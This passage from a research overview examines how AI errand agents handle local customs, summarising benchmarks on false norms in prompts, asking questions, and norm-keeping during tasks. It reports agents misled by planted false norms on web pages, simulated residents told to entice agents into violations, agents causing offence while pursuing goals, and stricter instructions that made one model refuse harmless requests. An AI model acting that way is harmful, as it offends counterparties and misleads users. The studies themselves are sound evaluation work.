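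In a second test, the models chose among answers from several regions, with no region named. With no preference, they would have chosen each region about 20% of the time. They chose Central India's answer 25% to 29% of the time and North India's 22% to 26%, and the regions they chose less often than expected were mainly the East and West. As an explanation, Madhusudan and colleagues point to the large amount of Hindi text online and the reach of Hindi films. Even when an agent knows it is dealing with India, it may default to the customs of Delhi or Bhopal in a Kolkata shop.

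Five people are a very small sample for a region, and the researchers recruited them online, so the answers may miss rural customs and the customs of people who don't speak English. South India alone contains several states with their own languages and festivals. A larger sample might well find more disagreement within each region.

### Newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6. Eriksson and colleagues used both to prepare their paper but tested neither, and nobody seems to have published results for either on the 90-society test. They may do better, although the later models in that study showed no clear progress. GPT-5.4 scored slightly below GPT-5 on both measures, but the comparison isn't fair because only GPT-5 reasoned before answering.

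*ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested 21 slightly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on statements that misplaced a norm. It classes an answer as harmful if the model accepts the mistake or adds another. When a statement presented one country's custom as a duty for everybody, the models usually spotted the mistake and gave harmful answers only 2% to 17% of the time. The rate was 41% to 71% when a statement moved a custom to a nearby country. So the models often knew that a custom was local but not where it belonged.

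Errors in the test may account for part of that second figure. It lists the rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice as Chinese, but Japanese diners avoid this too, for much the same reason. The test would therefore mark a model wrong for correctly accepting the rule for Japan. The test also relied on GPT-5.5 to write all the statements and judge all the answers, although two judges from other companies ranked the models in almost the same order.

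Liang and colleagues also asked the models to sort norms into universal and local ones. Six models sorted at least 97% correctly, yet 40% to 42% of their answers to the misplaced statements were harmful. Across all 21 models, skill at sorting had almost no relation to how well they answered those statements (a correlation of 0.09). A developer whose model does well on a quiz about customs still has to check what it tells a user who has a custom wrong.

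## How can an agent find out which norm applies?

An errand agent can learn about a place's customs from sources beyond its model's training. It can study the details of the job, read a travel guide, check its notes from earlier errands or ask someone. These sources often conflict, so the agent also has to decide which to believe.

### Six cues and how they mislead

- Where the errand takes effect: this is the best starting point, but an address can mislead. The consulate's office may be in Chicago, while its staff follow the procedures of another country's foreign ministry.
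- Language: a dealer's English page shows that foreigners buy there, not that the dealer follows American customs. Arabic or Spanish narrows the search to a region at best.
- Currency: the rug costs $1,900, but the dealer is still in Istanbul. The price in dollars probably means that the dealer sells to tourists.
- Posted rules: "service included" on a menu tells the agent most of what it needs to know about tipping. But an institution may not have updated its page for years.
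- The counterparty's replies: these come from someone who knows the custom, but silence is hard to read, and an Iranian driver who says "be my guest" still expects the fare.
- The user's instructions: "tip the driver 20%" is a decision about the user's own money. "Drivers in Tokyo expect 20%" is a claim about Tokyo, and the user may be wrong.

An agent shouldn't count related cues as independent evidence. An English page, a price in dollars and free shipping to America all suggest that the dealer has foreign customers, so the three together are only slightly better evidence than one of them.

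Models can also recognize a cue and fail to act on it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote conversations with hints about the user's country, such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac. They showed the models a picture and asked for a temperature, distance or price in units that suited the user. The best model from each developer named the right country about 80% of the time with one hint and nearly always with two. The models chose the right units much less often. When prompted to work out the country before answering, the larger models chose the right units about as often as they named the right country.

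Those hints were about the user, so they can mislead an errand agent about the other party's customs. A message in American English with a budget in dollars is no evidence about customs in Istanbul. The developer could require the agent to write down where the other party is before it chooses a tip or an opening offer.

Even naming the right country can lead a model to stereotype. According to *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), models gave more stereotyped answers when an English prompt named the culture than when the prompt was in the local language.

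### What happens when someone states the wrong custom

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do when a prompt describes a custom correctly, incorrectly or not at all. Its benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries, which the researchers built with a language model's help from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to national customs. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the Atlas, Indonesians don't open presents straight away, so the host should put it aside. For each scenario, the researchers also wrote a contradictory norm that reverses the documented custom. Here, the contradictory norm is that people open presents immediately.

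The test covered three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. In one version, the model chose between two actions. In the other, it wrote its own advice, and two other language models, used as judges, decided whether the advice matched the documented custom. The judges agreed with human raters about 86% of the time. The table gives the share of written answers that matched.

| What the prompt included | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
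|---|---|---|---|
| The situation only | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| The country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| The true norm | 76.0% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
| The country and the true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| The country and a contradictory norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

Naming the country raised the scores by 15 to 23 points. It helped least for Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, because the models' answers already leaned towards those countries' customs. With no country in the prompt, the answers matched the customs of these five countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other 70. Naming the country cut this gap to 7 to 9 points. The name of the United States also changed the internal state of all three models less than any other country's name did, as if the United States were already the default.

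Giving the models a contradictory norm lowered their scores by 32 to 47 points compared with giving them only the country. All three did worse than when they had no information about the place. When they only had to choose between two actions, they picked the right one 29% to 44% of the time, worse than guessing.

### Evidence that the models knew better

A model that gives bad advice about Indonesian presents might never have learned the custom. To check, Arif and colleagues looked at scenarios that a model had answered correctly when told only the country. Once they added the contradictory norm, Llama gave the right answer in 25.5% of these scenarios and Gemma in 17.6%.

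The researchers then left the false norm in the prompt but blocked the model's attention to it while the model wrote its answer. Attention is the mechanism language models use to draw on earlier words. In scenarios that the models had got right from the country alone, correct answers rose to 88.9% for Llama and 85.7% for Gemma. In scenarios they had got wrong, correct answers rose to only 13.9% and 25.8%. So in most of the first group, the model still had the right answer available and the false norm had overridden it.

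Qwen's design doesn't allow this kind of blocking, so the researchers erased the false norm from its internal state at an early stage. In the scenarios Qwen had previously got right, this raised its accuracy from 53.3% to 93.4%.

Llama and Gemma were easier to mislead when a prompt that gave a false norm also named the country. Llama gave the right answer in 17.9% of scenarios when the prompt named the country, compared with 28.4% when it didn't say where the norm applied. The place name seems to have made the claim more believable. Only 5% to 14% of the models' answers that missed the documented custom expressed any doubt.

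How the prompt presented the false norm made an even larger difference. The next table shows the share of correct answers when the researchers changed the presentation but not the norm.

| How the prompt presented the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| As coming from a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| As a plain statement | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| As hearsay | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
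| Followed by the user's doubts | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Qwen looks much more robust than the others until the false norm comes from a guide, when it does slightly worse than they do.

The researchers also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on selected examples. Training on good advice about 67 countries improved the models' answers when they were given only the country. But it also made them more likely to accept a false norm, and their rate of correct answers under a contradictory norm fell to 4–15%. When the researchers added examples in which the answer corrects a false norm, that rate rose to 85–93%. The improvement extended to eight countries they had left out of the training.

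This training mostly improved how the models weigh a claim. When given only the country, none of the trained models matched the documented custom more than 79% of the time. They also became 5 to 7 points worse at following true norms. That decline could matter to an Indonesian user whose own family opens presents at once, because a model that has learned to distrust claims about customs may correct the user when the user is right.

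CultureLens uses one guide, English prompts and fairly small models. Larger models may be harder to mislead, but they can probably still be misled, since Liang and colleagues found that newer models often accepted a custom that a prompt had wrongly attributed to a neighbouring country.

### Travel guides, web pages and confident users

Agents often read stated norms in travel guides. If an agent reads a blog claiming that drivers in Tokyo expect a 15% tip, it may believe the claim even though its model would have answered correctly without it. The agent would then tip the driver and tell the user that it had followed local custom.

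Web search gives an agent limited help with customs. *MSQA* (2026), a test of short factual questions about many cultures, found that search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite by 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. Search engines index many local sources poorly, and models don't always connect what they find to the right culture. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) found that search improved models' scores on multiple-choice tests of cultural knowledge, but models using search did poorly on a test of avoiding stereotypes. Human raters found no clear improvement in the answers' cultural awareness.

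An agent could protect itself by writing down its own answer before it reads anything. If a page then contradicts that answer, the agent should treat the question as open and look for independent evidence, such as a notice from a local taxi company. It should count ten travel blogs that copied one another as a single source.

The developer could also label web pages as unverified, since the models resisted hearsay better than they resisted a guide. But the label shouldn't make the agent ignore what it reads. In CultureLens, Llama scored 58.2% when given the country's name and 92.6% when also given a true norm, so an agent that distrusted every page would lose much useful information.

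An agent should take similar care with a user's confident claims. If the user writes "everyone tips in Tokyo, so add 20%", the agent should say that the evidence suggests otherwise and ask whether the user still wants to tip. Repeating the claim as fact would make the user more certain of it.

### Writing the norm down first

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes finding the norm a separate step. The researchers trained one language model to read a situation and write down the norms that apply. A second model, which they left unchanged, used these norms to write its advice.

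On 483 questions from a test called SafeWorld, the share of answers that included at least one relevant norm rose from 52.4% with no help to 76.8%. Looking norms up worked less well. When the second model instead received the three closest entries from the training collection, the share was 49% to 51%, slightly lower than with no help. The collection came from only 610 norms, so the closest entries may often have been irrelevant to the question.

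Two people then checked the answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had written each answer. They confirmed a gain of 22 points over answers written without norms. But an untrained model shown three examples wrote norms that worked about as well as the trained model's. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit just by having the agent write down the norm before it acts.

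Users can also check a written norm. If the agent's plan includes "drivers in Tokyo don't expect tips", a user who has lived there can confirm or correct it before the agent pays. But the system doesn't estimate how likely each norm is to be true, and it has no procedure for norms that conflict. Judging by CultureLens, the second model would probably follow a false norm as readily as a true one.

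An agent may also know the right norm and still misapply it. *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark covering 53 countries and regions, found that models made better judgments when the prompt supplied the relevant customs. For larger models, the main difficulty was then applying the customs rather than knowing them.

### Learning from earlier conversations

An agent that keeps notes could correct a wrong guess the next time. Liu and colleagues ran a test with 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In the test, a character grants a request only if the model follows an unstated custom. A judge model gave the tested model 1 for following the custom, 0 for following it partly and −1 for breaking it.

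The researchers compared two kinds of memory. With one, the learner updated its notes at every turn on what the other person seemed to believe and want. With the other, it wrote general rules after the conversation ended, which might include offering business cards with both hands. The table shows average scores across the five cultures for six small models. The scores with memory come from the second and third attempts at the same scenarios.

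| Learner | No memory | Notes at every turn | Notes after each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-E2B | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama3-3B | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

Every model did better when it waited until the end of the conversation, perhaps because a single remark in the middle is weak evidence of a custom. But the best model averaged only 0.34 out of 1, with 0.51 in New Zealand and 0.23 in China and Japan.

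These scores somewhat overstate the benefit of the memory, because the learner could read its notes on the same scenario it was repeating. An errand agent seldom gets to repeat a booking with the same person after a mistake. The researchers also tested the notes on new scenarios from the same cultures, which is closer to what an agent would face. Scores rose by 0.12 points for Gemma4-E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B, though Qwen3-8B did not improve in Saudi Arabia.

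In a small extra test, the researchers reversed 15 customs. In one of them, people owed special respect to children rather than to their elders. Notes raised Gemma4-E4B's score from −0.42 to −0.03, which suggests that a model can pick up some customs that its training text doesn't contain.

All the learners had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, so larger models may learn more. The same model played the characters and judged the conversations. Human checkers accepted 92% of a sample of 60 verdicts.

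People abroad also learn by watching others, and agents seem to be bad at this. *NormGym* (2026) placed agents in communities with unfamiliar norms and found that they learned only from their own violations, not from seeing other agents follow or break a rule. Training hardly improved this. If an agent learns only from its own mistakes, a real restaurant or dealer has to deal with each one. A developer could share the lessons among all its agents so that fewer people face the same mistake, but a wrong lesson would spread just as fast.

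The chance to learn a norm helps an agent that manages to use it. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer had to follow a debating community's hidden norm before it could see the other agents' reasoning. Newcomers that followed the norm better went on to give more accurate answers.

### Constraints that come out in conversation

Some of the relevant customs are the user's own, and the user may not think to mention them. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates users from ten places in East and Southeast Asia who ask for practical help and reveal their circumstances gradually, so the assistant has to infer what they haven't said.

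In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father is booking hotel space for the tea ceremony at his child's wedding. The assistant lists terms for the hotel to put in writing but omits fire safety, and the father has to point out that it matters because he plans to bring incense. The family's ritual and the hotel's rules both apply, and the assistant could have found the conflict by asking early what the family would bring.

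In a test of 18 models, with 14,610 conversations each, the models avoided every hidden taboo and safety problem in 81% of conversations on average, from 68% for Mistral Small to 91% for GPT-5.4. Giving GPT-5 mini the hidden information raised its rate by only 5.5 percentage points, so missing information can't explain all of its failures. Fine-tuning two smaller models on the best conversations raised their quality scores by 0.03 to 0.09 on a five-point scale.

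GPT-5 mini ranked first for overall quality, but it also simulated the users and scored the answers. Its scores were within one point of the human consensus 90% of the time, which reduces the concern that it was biased toward its own answers but doesn't rule it out.

### When is a question worth asking?

An agent can ask about a custom it is unsure of, but asking takes somebody's time. Decision theorists weigh that time against the value of information, which is how much knowing the answer improves the decision. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

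Suppose an agent is paying a tour guide and thinks there is an 80% chance that the guide expects a tip. Leaving out an expected tip would cost 10, counting the guide's lost income and the user's embarrassment. An unwanted tip would cost 4. The expected losses are:

- Tip: 0.2 × 4 = 0.8
- No tip: 0.8 × 10 = 8

Without more information, the agent should tip. A question that settled which norm applies would reduce its expected loss by 0.8, so it should ask only if the loss from asking is smaller than that.

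If p is the probability that the guide expects a tip, the value of a perfect answer is the smaller of 10p and 4(1 − p). It is 0.2 when p is 95% and 2 when p is 50%. It peaks at about 2.9 when p is 29%, where the agent expects tipping and not tipping to be equally bad. An agent that asked whenever it was less than 90% sure would ignore how bad each mistake is.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of calculation into an agent. A language model estimates what the user might want, generates possible answers to a question, and calculates how much each would improve the final choice. The agent asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In tests that included choosing flights and shopping online, the method matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 settings.

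The calculation depends on accurate probabilities. *MSQA* found that models were overconfident about cultural questions. If an agent puts the chance that a tip is expected at 95% when it should be 80%, it will value the question at 0.2 instead of 0.8 and ask too rarely.

Answers can also be wrong. Suppose the agent asks someone who is right 90% of the time, and that person tells it not to tip. The chance that the guide expects a tip falls from 80% to 31%. That is still above the 29% threshold, so the agent should tip. Asking is therefore worth nothing, because the agent would tip whatever the answer was. An adviser who is right 95% of the time could change the agent's decision, so asking them is worth 0.36.

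*CAPTURE* (2026) derives a simpler rule for cases where both mistakes are equally bad and the agent follows the answer it gets. The agent should ask if its own chance of being wrong is greater than the chance that the answer is wrong plus the burden of asking, measured as a fraction of the harm from a mistake.

Instead of asking, an agent can keep searching. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this choice for several agents that share one busy person. In its model, each failed search makes it less likely that an answer exists. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that some page answers the question, and a search finds an existing answer 60% of the time. The first search has a 30% chance of success, the second has 17% if the first fails, and the third has 8% if both fail.

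They also found that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can keep working while the person answers. The agent can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. For the Chicago errand, this means sending the user all the questions in one message before bedtime and comparing rugs while waiting for a reply. In the model, every successful search finds the right answer, which is too optimistic for customs.

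### The user or the counterparty?

The user is the best source on their own preferences but is less reliable on foreign customs. In the taarof test by Gohari Sadr and colleagues, people with no Iranian background did about as badly as the models, so such a user can't advise the agent on how to answer an Iranian driver.

The counterparty usually knows the custom but may gain from misdescribing it. Suppose the guide in the earlier example always says that tips are customary when they are, and says so half the time when they aren't. Only the answer "no" can change what the agent does. That answer comes up 10% of the time and saves 4 when it does, so asking the guide is worth 0.4, half as much as asking an honest expert. In Iran, the agent might have the opposite problem, because a guide may decline a tip just to be polite.

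Asking the counterparty also takes up their time, which the agent should take into account even though it isn't the user's time. A hotel receptionist can be a better person to ask about tipping a driver than the driver, since the receptionist won't receive the tip.

The wording of the question matters too. Staff can answer "Is service included?" or "Is this price fixed?" without embarrassment. But if the agent asks a guide "How much should I give you?", the guide has to choose between seeming greedy and losing money.

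On the Chicago errand, the agent doesn't need to ask whether to tip the driver in Tokyo, because the evidence against tipping there is already strong. If the user falls asleep before answering its questions about dinner and the rug, the agent should choose whatever is easiest to change in the morning. For the rug, that means asking about it without making an offer.

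## Do agents keep to local norms while they finish a task?

An agent that has found the right custom still has to follow it while it searches, fills in forms and pays. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) describes CASA, an early test of this on shopping sites and discussion forums. The test uses 618 requests that would each break a custom in one of 17 countries, and checks whether language models detect the conflict. In one request, a user asks for a clock with a loud tick as a present for a friend in China who has just had a baby. People in China associate giving a clock with "sending off to the end", so it is an unlucky present for a birth.

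Each model answered the requests twice, once as an ordinary chatbot and once as a web agent given a page and a list of possible actions. The table shows how often each model recognized the problem.

| Model | Shopping, chatbot | Shopping, agent | Forum, chatbot | Forum, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 8% | 57% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 22% | 5% | 47% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 12% | 51% | 9% |
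| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 9% | 41% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 3% | 53% | 1% |

According to the paper's summary, agents' awareness is below 10%, which is true of every model except GPT-3.5 when shopping. Chatbots and agents differ most on the forums. When shopping, even the chatbots missed most of the problems. The format may explain part of the difference between them, because a chatbot replies in sentences while an agent mostly clicks or searches.

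Qiu and colleagues also tested agents on misleading websites. They changed the request from a clock to just a present, and sent the agent to a page that sold only loud clocks. GPT-4o chose an unsuitable item in 46% of the shopping cases and relied on misleading comments in 57% of the forum cases. Again, the summary's figure of over 40% doesn't hold for every model. GPT-3.5 failed in 25% of the shopping cases, and GPT-4o mini in 15% of the forum cases.

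These agents were bad at ordinary errands too. GPT-4o finished only 9.6% of standard shopping and forum tasks on the same kind of site. Some agents also avoided violations by accident. A version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on cultural knowledge chose an unsuitable item only 7% of the time, but the researchers read its harmless answers and found that it had often given up early or searched for a phrase from the request. Later agents finish far more of their tasks, so researchers can now study whether they keep to norms while doing them.

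### A day in a simulated town

*LIVECULTUREBENCH* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a town of 110 places, such as flats, offices, restaurants and shopping malls. Its 1,000 residents have ages, jobs, households and nationalities drawn from Melbourne's census. Each tested model played every resident in turn, from seven in the morning until ten at night, with an overall goal and a list of tasks to finish at particular places. It could walk, talk, use a phone, wait or do something the place allowed, such as ordering food.

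Every place has a list of norms for each of 11 nationalities. The tested model knows its resident's nationality but doesn't see the norms. The other residents, played mainly by Gemini 3 Pro, see the norms and have instructions to "entice the target agent into violating these norms". For example, they might suggest being rude in a quiet place.

The table gives the share of tasks each model completed and its score for following norms, on days when the people it dealt with came from one culture and on days when they came from seven. The violation rate is 1 minus the norm score.

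| Model | Tasks completed, one culture | Tasks completed, seven | Norms kept, one culture | Norms kept, seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
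| Ministral 3 14B | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that agents complete tasks at the expense of local norms. In more mixed company, the share of completed tasks fell by at most 0.10, while the norm score fell by up to 0.37. The two Ministral models also completed more tasks than any Qwen or Llama model but followed fewer norms than most of them.

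This is fairly weak evidence that agents trade propriety for task completion. If they did, they should complete more tasks on days when they break more norms, and the averages can't show whether that happens. The scores also vary erratically. Ministral 3 14B scored 0.16 with five cultures and 0.40 with six, which suggests that some groups are small. A resident who meets people from seven cultures has probably also had more conversations, and so more chances to make mistakes. The results do show that an agent can finish most of its day's tasks while breaking many of the norms on the list.

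Scores also varied by setting, and most models did best in flats and parks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.78 in both, but 0.62 in offices and 0.59 in restaurants, where more errands take place. Scores were especially low for Scottish and Filipino residents, although the town has only about 20 Filipinos.

The town also tests the wrong person's customs for an errand agent. The norms depend on the resident's nationality, so a model playing a Vietnamese accountant in a Melbourne office has to behave as Vietnamese people would expect. On the Chicago errand, the agent would have to follow American customs in the Istanbul rug shop. Some of the violations may also come from the model following its instructions, which tell it to behave realistically and add that "you don't need to be polite all the time".

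### How reliable was the judge?

Gemini 3 Pro also acted as the LLM judge, marking each of the local norms as broken or not at every step. Pham and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 200 test cases. It caught 91% of the violations that people had marked, and people had also marked 88% of the violations it reported. It did better on the other four things it judged, such as whether a reply made sense in the conversation.

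An error rate like this matters more when violations are rare. If half of the test cases were violations, the judge wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless ones. If agents in the town really broke 5% of the norms, a judge with those error rates would report about 16%. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the absolute rates, but it may also be biased, because the judge was a Gemini model and two other Gemini models came first and second.

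The researchers tried to measure the judge's uncertainty with a method called conformal prediction. The judge keeps giving verdicts on the same case until at least one should match the human answer with a chosen probability, according to a rule fitted to 200 further human-labelled cases. Error rates stayed within the chosen limit. But a set of verdicts that contains both "broken" and "not broken" only shows that a person should look at the case. Pham and colleagues accept that their judge can't replace human judgment.

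### Does a model use what it knows?

We can't tell whether the models in the town broke norms through ignorance or carelessness, because nobody checked whether they knew the norms. Wu, Lian and colleagues (2025) did check models' knowledge of norms in *SocialCC*. They wrote 3,060 scenarios covering 60 countries, in which two characters from different cultures have to agree on something. In one, the characters are choosing flowers for a Dutch friend's graduation, and one of them proposes white lilies, which Dutch people associate with mourning.

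In each conversation, a second model first makes the bad suggestion, to see whether the tested model objects. It then hints that something may be wrong, to see whether the tested model can name the custom. Finally, it proposes something that goes against a value widely held in the friend's country, such as working overtime in a place where people prize leisure. GPT-4o judged the results and agreed with human labels more than 88% of the time.

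| Model | Noticed the problem | Knew the custom | Reached the goal but caused offence | Reached the goal without offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 53% | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 61% | 50% | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37% | 50% | 48% | 49% |

GPT-4o knew the most customs but noticed far fewer problems than GPT-4.1. In at least 16% of the scenarios, it let the bad suggestion pass but could name the custom when given a hint. Wu and colleagues emphasize this gap between knowing a custom and acting on it.

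By contrast, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B detected more problems than they could explain. Wu and colleagues found that models sometimes avoid a mistake by analogy. A model may have learned that chrysanthemums suggest mourning in China but not that they also do in the Netherlands, and it picks another flower there to be safe. An errand agent could use the same caution where local customs are unfamiliar to it.

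The models almost never gave up their goal to respect a custom. GPT-4o did so in 0.1% of scenarios, or about four conversations. This is weak evidence of a single-minded pursuit of the goal, because most of these scenarios don't force a choice. The characters can buy sunflowers instead of lilies and still have a present. The more worrying figure is the 42% to 50% of conversations in which these models reached the goal but caused offence, when a polite alternative was probably available.

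Similar gaps appear outside culture. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models move around simple grid worlds and estimated the models' beliefs from their answers to questions and their internal states. The models often had the information they needed but didn't act on it reliably. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that do well on written moral dilemmas but behave destructively as agents with conflicting goals.

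### When the agent lacks the rule

A capable agent can still fail just because it lacks knowledge. *NormGym* tests whether agents can pick up a community's unfamiliar norms. All 50 norms are made up so that no model could have seen them in training. Sixteen are about queuing, such as one for lining up in a zigzag.

Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals, but it finished the whole task without breaking the norm only 55.3% of the time, compared with 44.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, and on the queuing norms alone it rose from 21% to 92%. These agents were already looking for a norm, because they had to write down their best guess at every step, but they didn't know what it was.

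The result probably also applies to customs that few people write down, such as how low a first offer to a rug dealer can be. It is weaker evidence about tipping in Tokyo, which guidebooks cover well.

### When the agent overlooks a rule it knows

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on 550 tasks in simulated scenes. The tasks involved norms that models almost certainly know, including waiting in a queue, washing used dishes and staying out of private rooms. Each task could be completed in at least one polite and one impolite way, and the instructions never mentioned the norm.

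The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. None of them put back a shared object or washed the dishes they had used unless the prompt mentioned a norm. A broad reminder, such as the words "traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%.

The researchers then tried other kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro.

| What the prompt added | Reached the goal | Followed the norm |
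|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms from a large collection | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% |

The description listed facts such as where people were standing or who owned an object, without mentioning any norm. It worked almost as well as stating the rule, so the model must have had the rule already and failed to connect it to the scene. But the people who wrote the descriptions had picked out the facts that mattered, which is a strong hint. The models also had to spot those facts in a picture, which might be harder than what an agent does when it reads a booking page.

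The general norms hardly helped. The researchers didn't check whether the five retrieved norms suited the task, so a better search might have helped more. But even if a developer gives an errand agent a long guide to Japanese customs, the agent may not use it at the right moment. It may help more to have the agent note, before it pays, that the driver is in Tokyo, the tip is optional and the ride hasn't started.

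Models sometimes fail even when they notice the norm. As the prompts became more explicit, the models overlooked fewer norms but more often gave up either the norm or the goal to satisfy the other. These trade-offs rose from 7% of trials with no reminder to 22% when the prompt stated the rule.

Zhao and colleagues kept the models, scenes and goals the same and changed only the prompt, so their results are the best evidence that an agent can break a norm it knows. However, they didn't compare cultures, and they warn that the norms they used aren't universal.

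### Instructions that reward finishing

A model may also neglect a norm because its instructions give the norm no weight. The original CASA agents could stop if a task was "impossible", but their instructions didn't explain what that meant. Qiu and colleagues changed the instructions to count breaking a cultural norm as a reason to stop, and added two examples. GPT-4 then recognized 32% of the shopping problems instead of 5%, and 53% of the forum problems instead of 6%. Describing the agent as culturally aware raised the scores only to 7% and 12%.

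The stronger instructions made GPT-4 less useful on shopping requests that broke no custom, lowering its score for these from 91% to 72%. They also didn't reliably protect agents from misleading pages. With them, GPT-3.5 chose fewer unsuitable presents but relied on misleading forum comments in 62% of cases, up from 48%.

*Exploit or conform?* (Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2026) shows how much wording can change how a model responds to a norm. The researchers had three open models play a game in which two players share a benefit if at least one of them pays for it. If both pay, each gains $2.25. If only one pays, that player gains $1.50 and the other gains $3. If neither pays, both get nothing. The researchers also told the models what percentage of the community thought paying was good.

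When the prompt didn't explain why the community's opinion mattered, the models generally paid less often as more people approved of paying. They seem to have treated the approval as evidence that the other player would pay, so that they could safely not pay. When the prompt said the user cared about money, consistency and fitting in with the community, the models paid more often as approval rose.

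An errand agent could make the same mistake. If it learns that Tokyo restaurants trust diners to turn up, it could take that trust as a reason to book two tables or to book only one. A user who asks only for the best result may unintentionally encourage it to book two.

In a second game, a Prisoner's Dilemma, the models had to announce which choice they thought was right. As approval rose, they announced more often that people should pay, but they almost never paid themselves. An agent may therefore make two reservations even if it agrees that restaurants shouldn't have to keep empty tables.

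These experiments varied the agents' instructions but not their training. Developers also train agents to complete tasks, which could have the same effect even when the instructions are balanced. None of these studies compared models that differed only in how strongly their training rewarded finishing, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

### Working in other languages

The tests of shopping, flowers and simulated scenes were in English, so weaker performance in other languages can't explain the agents' failures in those tests. It could still cause further failures when an agent writes to a dealer in Turkish. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how large this effect could be.

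The benchmark contains 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, with separate versions for American and British English. The agent works for an invented person, such as a pharmacy's stock controller in Cardiff or a coordinator at a home-care charity in Lyon. It edits spreadsheets, writes emails and keeps calendars. It succeeds only if the result is correct and every file it had no reason to touch is unchanged.

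Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 49.2%, followed by GPT-5 with 48.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 58.4% of the American tasks and 38.6% of the Chinese ones. The paper reports that every model scored higher in English than in Chinese, but in its own results the small model Qwen-3-4B scored 13.8% in both American English and Chinese. The larger Qwen-3-32B, made by the same Chinese company, also had a smaller gap than usual, with 56.0% in English and 43.5% in Chinese.

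WorldBench tests localized office work, not etiquette. In the Lyon task, the agent multiplies 112 kilometres by a rate of €0.38 and fails unless it writes the answer with a comma, as people do in France (42,56, not 42.56). The task involves no queuing, tipping or haggling, and nobody who could take offence.

Ranaldi and colleagues read 400 failed attempts and found that in 6.8% of the English ones the agent had used another place's conventions, such as an American date in an Italian document. The share was 21.4% in the other languages and 26.9% in Chinese. On average, the nine models failed 64% of the English tasks and 71% of the rest. At those rates, wrong conventions would account for failures on about 4% of English tasks and 15% of the others. That 11-point difference is larger than the 7-point difference in overall failure rates.

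The agents had usually understood the instructions, but they followed a default norm from somewhere else even though the user's profile and files made the location clear. Models do the same when nobody names a place.

The comparison between languages is approximate because the researchers wrote separate tasks for each language. They balanced the tasks' length and type, but some sets may still be harder than others, so they warn against attributing the differences to language alone. Translating one set of tasks would avoid that problem, but translated tasks can keep their original setting. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026) gives the example of a question about returning bottles on a road trip that was still set on American highways after translation into Korean. Agents often translate such questions back into English and solve the American version.

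### Which explanation matters most on an errand?

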